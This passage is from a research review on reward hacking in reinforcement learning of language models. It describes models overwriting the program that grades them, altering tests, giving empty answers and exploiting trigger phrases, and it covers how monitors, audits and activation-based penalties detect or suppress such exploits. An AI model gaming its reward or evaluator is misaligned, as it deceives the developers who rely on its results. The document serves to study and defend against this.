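In *Countdown-Code*, one Qwen model learned to cheat only after fine-tuning had introduced the behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned six models in all on solutions written by another model, a method called distillation. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 1.2% of these solutions contained cheating.

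Two of the six models, both from the Qwen family, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all. Without distillation, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance levelled off instead of collapsing.

The 1.2% is a frequency in the examples, not in the models' own answers, so it is not directly comparable with the 5.9% at which "let me verify" disappeared. The models may have picked up the habit to different degrees and so started reinforcement learning with different frequencies. Still, the result shows that removing nearly all cheating from distillation data may not be enough, at least for some models.

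An exploit can also fade and return. In experiments by Wu and Tang, models had access to the program that evaluated them. The models' early attempts to overwrite it failed, and they went back to ordinary solutions for a while. Later attempts succeeded, most readily when ordinary solutions seldom earned a reward. Phi-4-mini ended up cheating in 99.9% of its answers and solving 1.2% of the problems. A pattern that becomes rarer early in training may therefore return, particularly if the model can still get better at carrying it out.

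### What separates the errors that spread

The planted experiments suggested that a pattern's starting frequency and its association with correct work matter, and the multiplication experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* suggested that the number of questions on which an error works matters too. The natural cases can be compared with these only roughly, because none of the judge experiments reports conditional advantages and most give no starting frequency. The second column of the table gives the starting frequency where it was reported, and the last column shows what happened in training.

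| Rewarded error | Frequency before training | Questions on which it works | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that pass weak tests | 15% of passing samples | Each program fits one exercise | Share flat or slightly lower |
| An opening line with no solution | Not reported | Most | Collapse in the run described |
| Empty answers | Not reported | Many | 5 of 10 runs collapsed on MATH, 3 of 10 on GSM8K |
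| Lists of labels instead of a rule | Not reported | All | Plateau |
| Altered tests, after distillation | 1.2% of the imitated examples | All | Collapse in 2 of 6 models |

The first three rows cover an empty answer, a bare opening line and a wrong program. None of these is ever correct, so each must have a negative conditional advantage wherever other answers in its group are correct. Yet wrong programs stayed about as frequent, while the other two could come to dominate the outputs, so association with correct work doesn't explain the difference.

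Starting frequency doesn't explain it either. Wrong programs that passed the tests were already common, whereas an untrained model presumably gives few empty answers. But this comparison depends on what counts as one pattern, because the wrong programs were common only as a group, and any particular one was rare even on its own exercise.

An explanation based on how many questions an error works on fits the results better. Rewarding an empty answer on one question strengthens the same behaviour on all the others. Rewarding a wrong program for one exercise has little effect on the next exercise, unless the two programs share a habit such as ignoring unusual inputs. If training had strengthened such a habit, the harder tests should have exposed it on new exercises, but Zhang found almost no difference there.

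These studies also differ in their tasks, models and learning rates, so the comparison can't prove that reach is the cause. An error that works everywhere also doesn't always spread. Half of the MATH runs did not collapse under the original judge, and four of the six distilled models hardly cheated.

OpenAI's goblins, described earlier, are the nearest thing to a planted keyword in a deployed model, and the reward for them also had wide reach. But a model can mention a goblin and still give a useful answer, just as it could write "Certainly" and still do the sum. OpenAI noticed the habit because the word was conspicuous, and a habit with the same origin would be much harder to notice if it involved ordinary phrasing.

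## Can a harmful pattern be predicted, detected or suppressed?

The planted-trigger experiments suggest measuring a pattern's frequency f in the starting model's answers and its conditional advantage C(t) before training. Egashira and colleagues estimated both for their three-word phrases from 10,240 answers, 16 to each of 640 questions. Generating these answers takes fairly little compute, since they add only 8% to the 128,000 rollouts of a 500-step run and need no parameter updates.

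Obtaining the labels can take much more work. Every answer in a group needs an oracle label, because each advantage depends on the group's average. Using fewer labels quickly makes C(t) unreliable. "Let me verify" appeared in about 600 of the sampled answers, so its C(t) of −0.14 has a standard error of roughly 0.04. With a tenth of the labels, the standard error would be about 0.13, and even the sign of C(t) would be uncertain.

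A developer must also guess which patterns the verifier rewards by mistake. Egashira and colleagues knew the trigger because they had planted it. With a real verifier, a phrase may be a trigger if wrong answers containing it are accepted more often than other wrong answers in the labelled sample. But a trigger that appears in one answer out of 10,000 has more than a one-in-three chance of being absent from the sample, and it would still appear about 13 times during training even if it never became more common.

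### Simulating a training run

*SimHack* describes a simulator that predicts when an exploit will become dominant. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on programming problems with two kinds of loophole. In one, the model could influence the tests that graded its program. In the other, a program could pass by storing the answers to the examples in the question. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploited the loophole.

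For each training question, the simulator stores the probabilities that an answer is correct, exploits the loophole, or does neither. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities without generating text, computes their advantages as GRPO would, and updates the probabilities. Rewarding a behaviour on one question also changes the probabilities for other questions. The simulator estimates the size of these effects from completed training runs and uses them in place of a real model's shared parameters.

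It needs step-by-step records of these reference runs, with every rollout classified as correct, hacking or other. It also needs the planned run's settings and a sample of answers from its starting model.

In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6B model and predicted the onset for a 4B model under eight training setups. They compared the predictions with ten real runs per setup. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the setups had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real order. Using five real runs to predict the other five was less accurate (23.5% error, 0.67 correlation) because runs with identical settings varied so much.

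For one setup, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never reached half of the rollouts, in which case the researchers counted the last step as the onset. Without this setup, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. The simulator was also hardly better than five real runs at predicting the earliest onsets, which matter most to a developer who wants a safe stopping point.

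The predictions remained useful when the planned run used a larger model, a different learning rate, more rollouts per question or a different question order. But the planned run always drew on the same pool of questions and had the same loophole as the reference runs. So the simulator can't predict an exploit that nobody has identified yet.

The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the 4B model took 49. These figures exclude the initial sampling of 1,024 answers to each of 992 questions. This produced about a million answers, roughly as many as 20 average training runs generate. The method therefore saves computation mainly when a developer wants to compare many setups.

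The researchers used the simulator to choose four new orders for the questions. In real training, these orders delayed the takeover by hacking by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders. Hacking started earlier when easy questions came first than it did with many other orders. The researchers suggest that this happens because the hard questions are left for the end, and correct answers to them are rare and compete less with the exploit. This agrees with the payout rule from the earlier section on collapse.

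The simulator also estimates which questions spread hacking to others. With the second loophole, many of the incorrect programs that passed the examples were ordinary failed attempts. Programs with stored answers were much rarer at first, but they took over during training. Counting accepted errors before training would have drawn attention to the ordinary failures instead of the stored answers.

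### What the training record can't reveal

Both ways of predicting hacking use labels that don't come from the verifier. Moya and colleagues prove that the verifier's own record isn't enough to guarantee detection, even when it contains every question, answer and reward, as well as the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

Suppose two worlds have the same verifier, but every answer it accepts is correct in the first world and some are wrong in the second. If the same training program starts in both worlds with the same random seed, then at every step it draws the same question, samples the same answer, receives the same reward and makes the same update. The training records are identical, so an alarm that uses only the record must go off in both worlds or in neither. An alarm that detects hacking in 90% of runs in the second world therefore has a 90% false-alarm rate in the first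 (Proposition 4.1).

Proposition 4.2 shows that knowing some accepted answers are wrong isn't enough to identify them. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of answer, A and B, but only one kind is correct. The records are again identical in both cases, so a monitor gives any particular answer the same verdict in both and is wrong in one. A monitor that guesses at random still has at least a one-half chance of error in one of the cases.

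Proposition 4.3 applies the same argument to training. Moya and colleagues define selective control as making hacks less likely without making correct answers less likely. An update that reduces B and preserves A achieves selective control in the first world, but in the second it reduces correct answers and preserves hacks. A method that uses only the record therefore can't guarantee selective control in both worlds.

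The result also covers a common safeguard, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty limits how much the probability of hacks can change, but doesn't determine whether it rises or falls. This limit can be very loose. If the verifier initially accepts 30% of answers, the idealised theory bounds the change by √(0.35/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the bound is informative only if β is above 0.35, and the default in the *SimHack* runs was 0.001.

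The proofs, like the formula for the hacked share, assume a fixed verifier without false negatives. Allowing false negatives doesn't remove the problem, because the same pairs of worlds remain possible. More importantly, the proofs assume that the monitor has no independent knowledge of which answers are correct, so the guarantee must hold for every way of labelling the accepted answers, including absurd ones.

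Knowledge of the task rules out many of these possibilities. Anyone who can add and subtract decimals can tell that −33.054 is not the answer to 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A developer who knows that an empty answer can't solve an equation can detect hacking by counting empty answers. The propositions are therefore compatible with useful monitoring, but they imply that a successful monitor must use information about the task that the verifier didn't supply.

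A language model can detect reward hacking, although not reliably. Gupta and Joshi report that an auditing agent identified all six hacked runs in the study of judges with planted biases, without access to the judge. In another study, a detector that compared ten records of coding agents at a time reached a macro-F1 score of 0.63, where 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.0 to 0.4 on exploits classified as semantic in the survey.

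### Using an oracle for some of the steps

If a developer can't practically use an oracle at every step, they can use it occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating between the oracle and a faulty verifier. With the tolerance and "Certainly" rules, using the oracle for one step in ten was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. With "python", the same schedule only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing the collapse required the oracle on every second step.

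The reward rule may explain why "python" was harder to correct. With one oracle step in ten, Python-like text with a wrong result is still rewarded on the other nine, so its average reward is 0.9. The average reward for ordinary working equals its accuracy on both kinds of step, which is about 0.2 at the start. It can't exceed the reward for Python-like text until it is right more than 90% of the time. With an oracle on every second step, this threshold falls to 50%. "Certainly" doesn't cause the same problem because it doesn't replace ordinary working.

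In most of these runs, the trigger still spread until the faulty verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer. The model learned to combine the trigger with correct work, and this combination is stable. Suppose every answer contains the trigger and 90% are correct. On a faulty step, all answers earn 1, so there is no update. On an oracle step, only correct answers earn 1, so the model keeps improving at arithmetic. Neither step discourages the trigger, because every answer contains it.

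An occasional answer without the trigger wouldn't change this. If it is as likely to be correct as the other answers, it has no advantage on oracle steps, and on faulty steps it has the same disadvantage that ordinary working has among "python" answers. Alternating verifiers can therefore restore accuracy but leave a conspicuous habit, which would take a separate reward or further training to remove.

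The method also needs many labels. In a 500-step run with 256 rollouts per step, using the oracle on a tenth of the steps requires 12,800 labels, and using it on half of them requires 64,000.

### Correcting the update with audits

Moya and colleagues use correct labels more selectively. Their method audits some of the accepted answers for correctness. It uses the errors it finds to estimate which direction of parameter change would make hacks more likely, then adds a push in the opposite direction during training.

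This push can also suppress correct answers, because both kinds of answer depend on the same parameters. To avoid this, the researchers remove the part of the push that would change the average reward. Let v be the gradient of the average reward and w the gradient of the probability of hacks. The **projected audit correction** is

−λ × [w − (v·w / |v|²) × v],

where λ sets its strength. The part in brackets is at right angles to v, so to a first approximation the correction doesn't change how many answers the verifier accepts. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so any reduction in hacks must be matched by an equal increase in correct answers.

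In a model with two parameters, suppose v is (1, 0) and w is (0.4, 0.2), so the gradient for correct answers, v − w, is (0.6, −0.2). Pushing directly against w with a strength of 1 lowers the probabilities of hacks and correct answers equally fast, at a rate of 0.20. The projected correction, (0, −0.2), lowers the probability of hacks at a rate of only 0.04, but raises the probability of correct answers at the same rate.

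Ordinary training pushes hacks up at a rate of 0.40 in this example, so λ must exceed 10 before the projected correction makes them less common. Moya and colleagues' theorem also requires the correction to be stronger than the pressure from the verifier's reward. Their full guarantee further assumes that the audits cover every kind of hack the model produces.

They tested the method on the digit-replacement task, in which copying a partly wrong hint satisfies the verifier. The table shows results on new prompts, averaged over five runs.

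| Training | Correct answers | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO without audits | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Direct correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Direct correction, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The first row also helps explain why hacks took over when there were no audits. Hacks were already more common than correct answers when reinforcement learning began, which gives them an advantage in the softmax model.

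Projection helped earlier in training but didn't improve the final result. After five rounds, accuracy on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projected correction and 65.6% with the direct one. After ten rounds, the figures were 98.1% and 90.0%. In four of the five runs, the direct correction temporarily reduced the number of answers the verifier accepted.

The runs with partial auditing are the more useful test. If a developer audits every accepted answer and the verifier makes no false negatives, the developer knows the correct label of every answer and could use those labels in place of the faulty reward. With a quarter of accepted answers audited, the projected method needed an average of only 72 audits per run. These answers were chosen at random, so any accepted answer could be checked. A fixed set of audits could miss a kind of hack entirely.

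The small number of audits is partly due to the task. Each run had only 320 rollouts, and more than half of the accepted answers were hacks at the start. If only 1% had been hacks, 72 random audits would have found fewer than one on average. A 500-step run of the size used by Egashira and colleagues would need up to 32,000 audits at the same rate.

### Penalising an internal sign of shortcuts

Outside information other than correct labels can also help. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, identified suspicious answers using the internal activity of the models described earlier, which could alter the program evaluating their code.

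The researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about programming, that differed in whether they described taking an illegitimate shortcut. They ran 60 pairs through the model, recorded its internal activity at the last token, and averaged the differences within the pairs to get a direction that corresponds to shortcuts. This direction correctly separated the sentences in all 20 remaining pairs.

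An answer's shortcut score measures how far the model's internal activity for that answer points in this direction. When an exploiting and a non-exploiting answer are picked at random, the exploiting one has the higher score about 97% of the time. For directions representing unrelated features, such as formality and code style, the figure was only 51% to 57%, where 50% is chance.

During training, the software converts each score to z, the number of standard deviations it is above the group's average. In one version of the method, if z is positive, the software subtracts 2z from the reward before calculating the advantages. A program that compiled and passed its tests earned 3.5, and one that compiled but failed earned 0.5. An exploiting answer that passes with a z of 1.5 therefore drops from 3.5 to 0.5, the same reward as an honest failure.

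Gupta and Joshi report that the method reduced Phi-4-mini's exploitation rate from 99.9% to 24.9%. Its pass@1 on programming problems, measured without access to the evaluator, rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the same direction only while the model generated answers left the exploitation rate at 72.3%, because the remaining exploits still earned full reward and training continued to reinforce them.

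The score has weaknesses as a training signal. It is relative to the group, so an honest answer can lose reward just because it scores higher than other honest answers. If every answer in a group exploits the evaluator, those with below-average scores are not penalised. The method also depends on the exploit resembling a shortcut inside the model. It might miss a wrong program that the model wrote in an honest attempt, or a harmless-looking opener such as "Certainly".

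A model might also learn to exploit the evaluator in a way that doesn't raise the score. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during reinforcement learning, but they tested only models trained without the penalty. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the score stays reliable when training penalizes high scores.

Making it easier to earn reward honestly can also help. When Wu and Tang replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems without the exploit, but Llama-3.2-3B still returned to it. Limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each update made both models return to the exploit sooner.

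### A procedure for training with an imperfect verifier

The following steps combine several of Gupta and Joshi's reporting recommendations with the experiments above. No study has tested them together.

1. Before training, sample about 16 answers to each of several hundred questions. Use the exact starting model and the temperature planned for training, and run the verifier on every answer.
2. Label complete groups with the best independent check available. List the wrong answers that the verifier accepted and look for shared features. For each feature, calculate f, C(t) and the payout, and note how many questions it works on.
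3. Give the verifier answers that it should obviously reject, such as an empty answer, an opening line or a copy of the question. This can reveal triggers that are too rare to appear in the sample.
4. During training, log the verifier reward, the share of groups with mixed rewards, the length of answers, and the phrases and formats whose frequency is changing fastest. Save checkpoints regularly.
5. At regular intervals, label a random sample of accepted answers and another of rejected ones. If 100 accepted answers contain no errors, the hacked share is probably below 3%.
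6. Compare the verifier reward with the accuracy estimated from these labels. Repeat the comparison on new questions and, if possible, with another random seed.

The accuracy estimate has to weight the two samples in step 5 by the shares of answers the verifier accepts and rejects. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of answers, and 70% of the accepted sample and 5% of the rejected sample are labeled correct. The estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 5%, or 57%, even though the average verifier reward is 0.80.

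The independent check should differ from the verifier in more than size, because a larger language model may accept the same empty answers as a smaller one. The two would then agree even as accuracy fell.

| Warning sign | Probable meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward rises but labelled accuracy levels off | A plateau: the model is earning more rewards for wrong answers | Find what the accepted errors share, then repair the verifier or add oracle steps |
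| Verifier reward rises but labelled accuracy falls | A collapse: a rewarded pattern is replacing correct work | Stop, repair the verifier and return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Few groups have mixed rewards, but many answers are wrong | The reward no longer separates correct answers from wrong ones | Change the verifier, since more steps will teach the model little |
| A phrase spreads while accuracy improves | The phrase may accompany correct work, earn rewards by itself, or both | Check whether the verifier accepts wrong answers with the phrase more often than others |
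| Answers suddenly become much shorter or longer | The model may be giving empty answers or repeating itself | Read a sample before continuing |
| The language or format changes, then accuracy improves | The model may have found a way around false negatives | Correct the checker if the new style would bother users |
| A known exploit becomes rarer early in training | Training may have removed it, or early attempts may simply have failed | Keep tracking it, especially if honest answers rarely earn a reward |
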